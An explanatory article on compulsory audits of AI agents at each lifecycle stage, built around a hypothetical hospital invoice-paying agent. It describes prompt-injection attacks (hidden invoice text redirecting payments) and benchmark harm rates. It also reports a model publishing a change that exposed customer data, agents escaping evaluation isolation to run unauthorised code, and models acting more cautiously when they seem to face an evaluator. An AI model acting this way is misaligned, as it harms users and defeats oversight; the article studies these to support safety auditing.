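# Mandatory audits of AI agents at each stage of their lifecycle

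## What AI agents, audits and lifecycle stages are

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software, tools, memory and permissions that let it act over many steps with limited supervision. Agents write and run code, answer customers, fill in forms on websites and move money. A mandatory audit of an agent is a legally required examination in which an outsider compares the agent, or the company behind it, with stated criteria and reaches a reasoned conclusion that others can rely on. An agent changes a good deal between its model's first training run and the day its last user switches it off, so an audit regime may need to cover several stages of its lifecycle. Lawmakers have begun to put such requirements into laws and bills.

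A hypothetical hospital receives thousands of invoices a month and uses an agent to pay them. One company, the model developer, trained the general-purpose language model that the agent uses to read and reason. Another, the agent provider, built the invoice agent on that model and sells it to hospitals. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent. When a supplier emails an invoice, the agent reads the attachment, looks up the purchase order and the delivery note, compares the bank account with the one on file, and schedules the payment or passes the invoice to a clerk.

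### What an agent consists of

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides an agent into four parts: the model, a harness of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment in which the agent runs. The harness is also called a "scaffold", though that word usually covers all the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists eight components, including memory, the protocols through which agents exchange messages with tools and with each other, controls such as human approvals, and logs.

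IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of things its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides for itself how to reach a goal. The hospital can adjust either one alone. It can let the agent read the ledger but not write to it, or it can let the agent pay but require a clerk's approval above a set amount. If the model misreads an invoice, the result is a wrong line in a summary when the agent has read-only access, but money in the wrong account when it has payment rights.

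Attacks make the difference clearer. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, an attacker might use white text in an invoice to tell the agent to use a new bank account. Anthropic acknowledges that outsiders can exploit even a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the scaffold matters by running 11 models in five coding scaffolds, 51 combinations in all. Each of its 212 tasks contained a trap and had a harmless twin that required the same skills. Programs checked files, databases and server logs for harm. A task was scored only if the agent had passed the harmless twin in all four attempts, so that agents were not rated safe merely because they lacked the skills for the task. One harmful run out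 of four counted as causing harm. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, caused harm on 28.4% of tasks in a minimal scaffold, Mini-SWE-agent, and on 77.0% in OpenAI's Codex. It passed 96.2% of the harmless twins in both.

That gap is an outlier, since the rates for every other model differed by at most 15 percentage points between scaffolds. The safety ranking of the scaffolds also changes from model to model, which should worry an auditor more. Anthropic's Claude Code was the safest of four scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.8 (harm on 20.9% of tasks) and the least safe of five for Qwen3.8-Max (33.3%). Nobody could therefore test a model once and then add a standard correction for the scaffold. Feng and colleagues measured these rates under permissive settings, with the permission checks in Claude Code and the approvals and built-in sandbox in Codex switched off.

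The wording of a scaffold's instructions may be part of the cause. Codex's instructions tell the agent to "keep going until the query is completely resolved", and Mini-SWE-agent's contain nothing similar. In one Codex run, the model Kimi-K3 wrote in its reasoning that a requested change would expose customers' data. It considered pausing, but cited the instruction to work autonomously and published the change. In another Codex run, it stopped. Single runs like these illustrate how instructions can affect what an agent does, but they don't show how often this happens.

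Other tests show similar but smaller effects. In *ClawSafety* (2026), attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 40.0% of the time in one scaffold and 48.6% in another. What the provider attaches to the model also matters. In *AgentCanary*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked twelve models in a single scaffold by several routes. On average, unsafe outcomes occurred in 9% of cases when instructions were hidden in outside content, 42% when memory was contaminated, and 62% when "skills" (add-on packages of instructions and code) were compromised. One of the twelve models also did the scoring, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Skills were also the most dangerous route in *ClawSafety*, at 69.4%, but malicious emails succeeded 60.5% of the time there, so the 9% figure is a poor guide to the risk for an agent that regularly opens suppliers' emails.

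### Evaluation, audit and related terms

An evaluation is a test that measures what a system can do or tends to do. The agent provider might give its agent 500 invoices, 50 of them with hidden instructions, and count the diverted payments. The count depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a system can do. If they put little effort into the hidden instructions, a vulnerable agent can appear secure.

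*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. If the agent provider claims that no payment above €5,000 leaves without a clerk's approval, for example, an auditor would read the configuration, check a sample of payments from the hospital's ledger, try to get round the limit, and report whether the claim holds. Evaluations can supply evidence for an audit, but the auditor also has to check whether the tested agent is the one in use and whether anyone acted on a bad result. An audit's assurance level is how much confidence its conclusion deserves, which depends on the auditor's access and effort.

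In an internal audit, the company's own staff do this work, as when the agent provider's risk department reviews the product before a sale. A third-party auditor belongs to neither the audited company nor its customer. The hospital is an outsider when it inspects the agent provider, but it is also the provider's customer, so it is not a third party.

Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a product or organisation meets a published standard, usually for a fixed period. The agent provider may hold a certificate for ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. The certificate is evidence that the provider manages security in an orderly way, but it doesn't show whether the agent would pay a forged invoice. A safety case is a structured argument by the company, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The provider might argue that one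 forged invoice can never cost more than €5,000, because the bank's software sets the limit and the agent can't change it. An auditor can then challenge the weakest step in that argument.

Monitoring means continuously observing a system in operation, such as by sending an alert whenever the agent pays an account it has never paid before. Brundage and colleagues say monitoring should also detect changes that might invalidate an earlier audit's conclusions.

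Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use "audit" only for a mostly retrospective, somewhat punitive check of a system's outcomes. They use "assurance" for constructive work that covers both processes and outcomes throughout the lifecycle. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for both. Their broader definition suits rules that begin at training, because an agent without users has produced few outcomes, so an examiner can check little besides test results and how the company works.

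### Six stages and three companies

An agent's lifecycle has six stages. The table shows where an auditor would have to look for evidence at each one, using the invoice agent as the example.

| Stage | What happens | Who holds the main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model developer trains the model; the agent provider may train it further on invoices | Model developer: training data, records of training runs, tests of early versions. Agent provider: the same for any training of its own |
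| Internal use | The model developer's staff put the model to work inside the company, often before customers can buy it | Model developer: activity logs, permissions, incident reports |
| Release | The model developer offers the model to other companies; the agent provider later puts the finished agent on sale | Model developer: tests of the model. Agent provider: the scaffold, the tools and tests of the whole agent |
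| Deployment | The hospital connects the agent to its mail, ledger and bank and sets its limits | Deployer: permissions, payment limits, approval rules. Agent provider: default settings |
| Operation | The agent pays invoices while suppliers, instructions and model versions change | Deployer: payments, clerks' decisions, complaints. Agent provider: step-by-step records of runs. Model developer: model updates |
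| Retirement | The hospital replaces the agent, or a company withdraws the agent or the model | Deployer: proof that the agent's access has ended. Agent provider: stored memory and remaining copies. Model developer: withdrawal dates |

Internal use is a separate stage because harm can start there. Feng and colleagues write that in July 2026 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations broke out of their isolation and ran unauthorised code on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

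Retirement is the stage existing schemes most easily leave out. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, also counts six stages, but they run from planning and design to operation and monitoring. MIT researchers used a language model to sort AI governance documents by these stages and found that the documents mention risks most often at the late stages of deployment and operation. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) finds that hospitals have little practical guidance on how to register, authorise, monitor, update and retire agents.

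Three more terms tie audits to stages. A trigger is the date, event or threshold that makes an audit due. A gate is a point that the agent may not pass until an audit has an acceptable result; the hospital's connection to its bank could be one. A material change is one large enough that people can no longer rely on an earlier finding; switching the invoice agent to a new underlying model is an example.

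One company can fill several of the three roles. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffold of its ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. At the other extreme, the Index places builder platforms such as HubSpot's Breeze, where business customers configure agents that run on OpenAI's models. The platform cannot foresee every use, the customer cannot inspect the model, and neither can fully see what the other contributed. The hospital and its provider are in much the same position.

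The boundaries between roles are also disputable. Brundage and colleagues count a company as a developer if it significantly extends a model's capabilities, for example by building an agent scaffold. Their proposal excludes companies that merely integrate someone else's system. An agent provider could plausibly fit either description, so a rule that used this definition would have to specify what counts as a significant extension.

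Evidence from one company is rarely enough. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if the model has been audited too. Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators and buyers who rely only on documents about the model may get false assurance about the agent, and the scaffold experiments support that warning. An auditor of the invoice agent therefore needs material from all three companies.

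### From internal audits to layered audits

The idea of auditing an AI system from conception onwards is older than today's agents. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji and colleagues, 2020) proposed a procedure for auditors inside the company that builds the system. The auditors define the scope of the review, map the people and processes involved, collect the documents, test the system and reflect on the results before launch. Internal auditors have access that outsiders lack, but they also have a conflict of interest.

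With large language models, the work was then split between companies. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander and colleagues, 2023) responded by proposing three connected layers of audit. Governance audits examine the organisation that develops a model, model audits examine the model after its initial training and before release, and application audits examine products built on it. For the invoice agent, the first two layers fall mainly on the model developer. The application layer covers the agent provider and the hospital together, although the provider wrote the scaffold and the hospital granted the permissions. Internal use and retirement do not have their own layers.

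Trials of end-to-end reviews remain small. Kim and colleagues built an interview protocol, a rubric of good practice and a report template for outside reviewers. They tried these on a tool that tags business documents for a large firm and one that helps a public agency allocate housing, and they interviewed six experts. Neither tool resembles an agent that can make payments. They call the results early evidence that the method is usable and finds real problems.

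### What agent companies publish

Without audits, outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish. The 2025 AI Agent Index systematically surveys that material. Staufer and colleagues used AI research tools to find 95 candidate agents and kept 30. Each had to work with little oversight, pursue complex goals through at least three tool calls of its own, change things in its environment, and handle loosely specified tasks. Each also had to be a public, general-purpose product that works without programming. Finally, it had to show signs of impact, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Twelve of the 30 are chat applications, five work in a browser, and 13 automate tasks for businesses.

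Seven of the researchers used public sources to fill in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, and a second person reviewed each entry. The companies had four weeks to correct the drafts, but they sent substantive comments on only four agents.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, for a total of 240 entries across the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these entries, or 56%. The share was 66% for business agents, the group closest to the invoice agent, and 44% for chat applications. Only four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself and not just its model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in the same paper counts two. Three agents had documents on outside testing.

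These numbers measure what companies disclose. A company may have run careful tests and kept them private, and another may have published a list of guardrails that do not work. The researchers ran no experiments to check. One of the eight safety fields covers known incidents, and an empty entry there may simply mean that nothing has gone wrong.

The Index excludes agents that companies use only internally and agents for a single domain, so an invoice agent sold only to hospitals would not have qualified. It relies on documents in English and Mandarin and describes the market as it stood on 31 December 2025. Above all, an auditor cannot learn from public documents how a particular deployer has set up its agent. The auditor would have to ask the hospital for its payment limit, its approval rules and the list of people who can change them.

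## The case for compulsory audits at several stages, and the objections

The argument for making audits compulsory at several stages has five premises:

1. Serious risks arise at more than one stage of an agent's life.
2. Some evidence about those risks exists at only one stage.
3. Audit findings expire as the agent changes.
4. Companies will not volunteer all the evidence.
5. Outsiders can gather enough of it at a bearable cost.

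Premises 1 to 3 support auditing more than once, but they apply equally to voluntary audits. The case for making audits compulsory depends on premise 4, and whether a compulsory scheme could work depends on premise 5. Someone who rejects only premise 4 could still want several audits but leave customers to demand them.

### Risks at more than one stage

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems emerge only after deployment. The data a system receives drift from its training data, users adapt to the system, and people find unplanned uses for it. The invoice agent could acquire a fault at every stage. Its model may learn in training to obey any text that looks like an instruction, the agent provider may give the agent broader payment rights than it needs, and the hospital may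 later raise the approval limit to save its clerks' time. Harm can also occur before an agent is sold, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal evaluation in July 2026.

A critic could object that most of these risks come from the model, so one thorough audit of it would protect every product built on it. Brundage and colleagues partly agree. They focus on model developers because improvements there benefit many applications at once, but they also want separate assessments of high-risk deployments. The scaffold experiments support such assessments, because the same model caused harm at different rates in different scaffolds. The objection is a good reason to spend more on auditing one model than on auditing each of the hundreds of hospitals that use it, but no audit of the model could examine the hospital's approval limit.

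### Evidence that exists at only one stage

Financial auditors examine a year's transactions after the year has ended. If AI companies kept good records, a single late audit could largely cover training data, test results and release decisions in the same way, so a duty to keep records could replace some early audits. However, by the time of a late audit, it would be too late to change early decisions.

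An audit at release can't replace a later one, because some of the facts the auditor needs don't exist yet. In nine of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed, the customer can choose among models from several providers, so nobody can test at release the exact combination that a particular customer will run. Evidence from operation may also be missing. For 12 of the 30 agents, they found no usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reached their limit. A rule that requires audits during operation would therefore also have to require logs.

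### Findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues warn that an assessment's accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They describe current outside assessments as one-off, and companies often update their systems without giving assessors access to the new version.

One objection is that an audit that takes several weeks may be out of date when it appears if its findings hold only for days. Brundage and colleagues reply that the parts of a company and its systems change at different speeds. An auditor can review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, training runs and releases when they happen, and settings and behaviour through automated monitoring. The auditor would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions no longer apply.

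Vadlamani and colleagues treat auditing as a statistical problem in which the auditor specifies a constraint and keeps estimating the risk that the deployed system violates it. Suppose the constraint is that the invoice agent diverts fewer than 1 in 10,000 payments, and the hospital makes 5,000 payments a month. Even if the agent diverts none, the auditor needs about 30,000 payments, or six months of data, to be 95% confident that it meets the constraint. This calculation assumes that payments are independent and someone would notice a diversion. If the provider switches to a new model after three months, the auditor has to start counting again. Monitoring alone is therefore too slow for rare failures, so auditors also have to attack the agent.

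### An invented example with 100 faults

An invented example shows how much a second audit can add. Suppose 100 faults eventually enter an agent: 30 in training, 20 while the provider builds it and 50 after deployment. Each audit finds 60% of the faults present at the time, and the companies repair every fault it finds.

| Audits | Found at release | Found in operation | Total found | Never found |
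|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release only | 30 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Operation only | 0 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Both, with separate blind spots | 30 | 42 | 72 | 28 |
| Both, with the same blind spots | 30 | 30 | 60 | 40 |

At release, 50 faults are present and the auditors find 30. The other 20 remain during operation, when 50 new ones appear. A second team that finds 60% of these 70 faults adds 42, bringing the total found to 72. But if the second team has the same blind spots as the first, it misses all 20 old faults and finds only 30 of the new ones, bringing the total to 60.

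A single operation audit would also have found 60 faults. When the two audits have the same blind spots, the release audit only lets auditors find 30 faults sooner. That can still be worth the money, because those faults never reach a hospital. An audit during training would raise the total only from 72 to about 75, so the case for auditing that early depends on timing and on evidence that later auditors can't get.

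The gap between 72 and 60 is a reason to vary the audits' methods as well as their dates. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessors can check a developer's safety conclusions by using a different methodology. A second auditor who reruns the first one's tests adds much less. However, the example counts all faults equally, and one fault that empties a bank account matters more than 50 that misspell a supplier's name.

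### What companies volunteer

Most of the companies that Staufer and colleagues surveyed publish little about safety, although capability scores were published for nine of the 30 agents. Some safety details would help attackers and others are trade secrets, but with so little published, buyers can't tell which companies are careful.

The main objection is that the leading companies are now asking for scrutiny. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and proposed embedding outside evaluators in the company, with the right to publish their findings. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that Anthropic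 could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor interviewed by Krywko, expects such redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

Voluntary schemes can work when the buyer bears the risk. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which companies pay to test consumer products because buyers avoid products without trusted certification. But a hospital has good reason to ask whether an agent will lose its money, and less reason to ask whether the same model could help someone attack a power station. Voluntary audits also put careful companies at a disadvantage, because they pay for audits that careless rivals skip. The 2026 offers weaken the claim that companies will hide evidence, but a rule is still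 needed to bind companies that make no such offer.

### Is the science ready?

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Models' answers can also vary with who is asking. Krywko reports that in August 2026 researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing only the identity of the person asking. When the person seemed to work at an AI lab, the answers tended to be more cautious. The effects were small on average, but a recognisable auditor may see better behaviour than customers do.

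Auditors can also disagree about how to interpret the same data. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer replied that a given score corresponded to the same rate of reoffending in each group. A later analysis confirmed both claims, so whether the tool was fair depended on how fairness was defined. Vadlamani and colleagues add that people agree even less on how to define safety.

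Audits can be useful even when tests are imperfect. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, for example that testers brought out everything a model can do. An auditor can then challenge a particular assumption instead of accepting or rejecting a score. Auditors can also check, with little new science, whether the provider tested the version it sells, whether the agent's payment limit works and whether managers acted on a failed test. According to Brundage and colleagues, tests by British and American government institutes have already found problems before release, which developers then fixed.

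The objection is therefore strong against a law that would block a release because of a single test score, but weak against one that requires auditors to check versions, permissions and records.

A shortage of auditors is a more practical problem. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires annual third-party audits of AI developers, and *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) objects that the law relies on "a profession that does not exist". The UK Government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, but calls the market nascent. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes existing work as fragmented and largely ad hoc. The number of companies is a poor guide to how many could audit an agent that moves money. A law can create demand for auditors, but if it takes effect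 before enough of them are competent, it will also lead to bad audits.

### False confidence

A passed audit may make people less careful. If the hospital hears that the invoice agent passed, it might stop having clerks check large payments. In the invented example, a release audit alone leaves 70 of the 100 faults undetected, some of which the clerks might have caught.

Financial auditing has long had this problem. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" between the public belief that an audit rules out fraud and the more modest task auditors perform. Enron and Wirecard collapsed in accounting scandals even though both had auditors. A narrow audit duty can also leave conduct unchanged. The Center for Democracy and Technology says in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that this appears to have happened with New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools, and warns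 that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than people.

Auditors can reduce the danger by stating what they examined, how confident they are and when the finding expires. For the invoice agent, "we diverted none of 500 test payments in version 3.2 with a €5,000 limit" is more useful than "safe". Buyers can also be falsely confident without audits, for example when they treat a document about the model as evidence about the agent. But clear wording only partly solves the problem, because the expectations gap in finance has persisted through decades of reform. A hospital should therefore keep its clerks' checks after the agent passes an audit, and a rule could require those checks for large payments.

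### Cost and delay

Critics of the Illinois law say it suits the leading AI companies and puts up barriers for startups. Reed (2026), in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'*, quotes Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, who regards the third-party audit as the one provision that goes clearly beyond California's law. Reed gives no figures, but the critics' argument is plausible. Part of an audit's cost is the same for every company, and Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that even their lightest type costs several hundred thousand dollars. A large developer could easily afford that, but it might put a ten-person agent provider out of business.

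Lawmakers could respond by matching audit requirements to each agent's risk and by letting small providers rely on an existing audit of the underlying model. The provider of the invoice agent would then pay only to have the agent's scaffold, tools and defaults examined. Shared audits could also help small companies compete, since a hospital that trusts an independent report has less reason to favour a well-known supplier. Exemptions based on size alone would be a mistake, because a small company's agent can hold the same payment rights as a large one's.

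Audits can also cause delay, mainly at gates, since auditors can examine an agent in operation while customers continue to use it. A badly designed gate can also reduce safety. If every change needed a new audit, a repair for a prompt-injection weakness would have to wait while attackers exploited the old version. Urgent repairs therefore need a faster route, with an audit afterwards. Oversight can also speed up adoption. Brundage and colleagues note that aviation leaders championed the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought aviation needed federal safety standards to reach its commercial potential. That example supports credible standards in general, but doesn't show that any particular AI audit would pay for itself.

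### Alternatives to compulsory audits

Lawmakers could instead rely on publication duties, liability, insurance or government testing. The table applies each to the invoice agent.

| Approach | What would happen | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Publication duty | The companies publish their tests and safeguards, and the hospital reads them | The hospital can't verify them |
| Liability | The hospital sues after a wrong payment | The contract may exclude the claim |
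| Insurance | An insurer covers wrong payments and sets conditions | The insurer may not understand the risk |
| Government testing | A public agency tests the model before release | The agency doesn't see the hospital's settings |

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that California's SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies powers to check their claims. The report presents this approach as an answer to the risk that lawmakers will entrench bad rules by acting early or leave people unprotected by waiting. This is a serious argument for starting with publication, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that the law caps financial penalties at $1 million. Publication also can't cover details that must stay secret,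 such as a working method for diverting payments. An auditor could examine the method and publish only the conclusion.

Liability gives companies a reason to find faults that no regulator has thought of, but this incentive can fail in two ways. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that software developers routinely disclaim liability, and that these disclaimers still hold even though courts threw out similar ones for physical products. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* observes that once damages exceed a company's assets and insurance, the company has no financial reason to care about still greater harm. The essay proposes punitive damages, which courts could impose before a catastrophe happens only if they had evidence of dangerous conduct. Audits could supply some of that evidence.

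Insurers' unease about cyber risks in the 2010s helped make multi-factor authentication standard, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. But insurance also weakens the incentive to take care, because someone else pays for the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that it therefore reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring, pricing and conditions more than make up for this. Insurers sometimes fail at that, for example when they underprice risks to win customers. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, and thinks AI developers would need a carefully designed insurance mandate. Even then, the Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) argue, insurance probably won't work without liability, since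 a company that isn't liable for harm has little to insure.

Government agencies can demand access and don't need to please a client. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire enough specialists or keep up with the industry. They prefer private auditors under public supervision, with the state setting standards and punishing negligent audits. Several of them work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, so they have a stake in that conclusion. Agencies could still run the tests that involve state secrets and leave routine examinations to private auditors.

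Trout's analysis also indicates that compulsory audits matter most for agents that could cause large losses to people outside the contract, who can do little in advance about an agent that might harm them. Market pressure and liability already do much to prevent small losses that fall on the customer. A hospital that loses €5,000, for example, can complain, sue or change its supplier.

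## What should trigger an audit

A rule that requires audits has to specify when each one is due. A calendar trigger is a date or an interval, such as once a year. An event trigger is something that happens to the agent or the companies behind it, such as a release, a new tool or a serious incident. A threshold trigger is a quantity that passes a set value, such as the computing power used to train a model, a developer's revenue or the money an agent pays out each month.

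A trigger makes an audit due, but lawmakers have to decide separately whether the agent must wait for the result. At a gate, such as the hospital's connection to its bank, the agent must wait. In a non-blocking review, it keeps running while the auditor works. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, recommends stronger outside evidence and explicit authorisation before a hard-to-reverse change is put to consequential use. Gates therefore suit new powers to move money, while a review is usually enough for a change that the provider can undo in minutes. The agent can also keep working with less authority until the review ends, for example with a clerk approving every payment.

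### Dates, events and thresholds

Calendar triggers are easy to enforce because anyone can see when a report is late. They also catch gradual changes that nobody thought to report. But they work poorly for products that change quickly. If a provider releases a new version every month and is audited once a year, the auditors examine a version that customers use for only one month of the year. A company that knows the audit date can also hold back risky changes until the auditors have left.

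Event triggers direct audits to where something has happened, but they rely on someone to notice and report the event, often an employee of the company that would pay for the audit. A rule should therefore name events that leave a record, such as a new model version or a new access right, and avoid vague terms like "major update". Events outside the agent matter too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI in robots and other machines, lists incidents and newly discovered hazards among the reasons to revisit a safety claim. For example, if attackers find a new way to hide instructions in PDF files, an earlier finding about hidden instructions is out of date even if the agent hasn't changed.

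Thresholds are predictable and can exempt companies whose systems pose little risk, but they usually measure a proxy for the risk. Brundage and colleagues give the example of early rules for frontier AI, which relied on the computing power used in pre-training, the initial phase of a language model's training. Since then, reinforcement learning (a later kind of training) and the computing power that a model uses while running have become more important. A developer can improve a model through either one without changing the amount of computing power used in pre-training.

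Such thresholds fit agents even less well. Suppose a ten-person company builds the invoice agent on another company's model. It trains nothing and earns only €2 million a year, so it would fall below any compute or revenue threshold that lawmakers set for large developers. But if 40 hospitals each pay €10 million a month through the agent, the agent handles €4.8 billion a year. Meanwhile, a large developer's tool for summarising meeting notes could exceed both thresholds.

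Brundage and colleagues suggest several thresholds, any one of which would be enough, so that a system with a dangerous specialised skill is covered even if its general abilities are modest. A rule for agents could add a threshold for authority, such as the amount an agent can pay each day without approval. Companies could evade this threshold by splitting one agent into two, so regulators would have to add up the payments of agents that share an account. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, sort agents into four tiers by the likely consequences of failure. They put financial account management in the second-highest tier, for significant but recoverable harm. They based the tiers on their own judgement and haven't yet tested the accompanying lifecycle framework.

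Every threshold will include some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest that technically knowledgeable regulators could quickly exempt the harmless ones. Thresholds are probably best for deciding which agents are subject to mandatory audits. Events can then trigger most audits, and regularly scheduled audits can catch whatever nobody reported.

### How long a finding holds

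Brundage and colleagues propose matching audits to the speed of change, while also taking account of risk, uncertainty and the assurance level. On that basis, software might compare the invoice agent's payment limit with the audited value every day. The bank's own limit may stay the same for years, but it also deserves a daily check because losses would have no cap without it.

The daily comparison would catch configuration drift, in which an agent's settings gradually depart from those the auditor examined. The hospital might raise the limit from €5,000 to €8,000 for a busy December and forget to lower it again. Each adjustment may have a good reason, but the hospital can end up running an unaudited agent without anyone having decided to.

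Brundage and colleagues suggest two ways to make findings lapse. A certificate could have an expiry date. Under what they call live certification, the company would instead keep a current record of the conditions behind the certificate, such as the model version and safety settings, and tell the auditor about upcoming changes. A material change would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed it. As precedents, they cite information security certificates, which require organisations to maintain their controls continuously, and aviation approvals, which organisations must seek to amend when changes mean they no longer meet the requirements. But AI systems may change far more often, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger recertification.

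*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a document with an expiry date and a machine-readable list of changes that void it. The list includes a new area of use, a more consequential type of action, the removal of a critical control, new access, new ways for agents to delegate work to each other, and any change to the model or harness that can alter tested behaviour. Software could detect most of these, but the last is harder to apply because almost any new model can behave differently.

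If an agent runs on a shared platform, a material change to the platform also voids the profiles that depend on it. One update could therefore void the audits of 300 hospitals on the same day, and qualified auditors are scarce. Re-auditing the platform once and then checking only the settings at each hospital would be more practical. The agents should be allowed to keep running in the meantime, because a lapsed finding means only that the evidence no longer covers the agent, not that the agent is dangerous. Stopping an agent that pays a hospital's suppliers could also leave the hospital short of medicines.

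### What makes a change material

A change is material if it undermines an earlier finding, so a change can be material to one finding and not to another. Suppose an auditor found that the hospital's agent ignores hidden instructions and that the hospital's bank rejects any payment above €5,000. Replacing the agent's model casts doubt on the first finding but not the second, while moving to another bank casts doubt only on the second.

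*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies similar reasoning to permissions, and calls the importance of a change "relational rather than intrinsic". It separates changes that don't affect an agent's authorisation from those that require a new evaluation, and identifies which of the latter lead to a change in what the agent may do. Its prototype mainly tests changes that clearly alter the agent's authority or that the system should clearly ignore, with less testing of the harder cases in between.

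An auditor can apply this idea by writing down the assumptions behind each finding. When something changes, the auditor does a partial audit, repeating only the tests whose assumptions the change affects. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends such targeted tests for minor changes, but says that changes to a system's physical authority, exposure to hazards or core behaviour may require a new evaluation of the whole system. A full audit re-examines the whole agent, although the auditor can reuse evidence about parts that haven't changed.

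Small updates can add up to a large change. Suppose an agent caught 98% of forged invoices at its last audit, and a rule allows any update that lowers this rate by at most one percentage point from the previous version. After ten updates, the agent could be catching only 88%, although no single update broke the rule. If the provider had to compare each version with the audited one instead, the second one-point drop would fail. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates has become a substantial one, but should weigh this against the extra burden on companies.

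### The EU's test and the FDA's change plans

The EU AI Act calls its version of material change "substantial modification". The term applies to high-risk AI systems, which must undergo a conformity assessment to show that they meet the Act's requirements. CERRE explains that a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then counts as new and needs another assessment. A customer who makes such a change takes on the legal duties of a provider.

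Under the Act's definition, a change must affect compliance, but *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, covers any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system. An audit trigger should use the broader wording. Until someone tests a new model, the provider can know only that it may affect compliance, so under the narrower wording a provider could decide without testing that nothing important has changed.

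A new conformity assessment also often involves no outside auditor. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers themselves assess most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, through "internal control". The Commission's online text doesn't yet include the 2026 amendments, which also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, as William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports. The rules might not apply to the invoice agent at all, since paying invoices doesn't obviously belong to any of the listed areas, such as employment, education or law enforcement. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually have no initial assessment to compare a change against.

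The maker of a medical device must generally apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) explains how makers of AI software can avoid repeated applications by submitting a plan for the FDA to review with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks.

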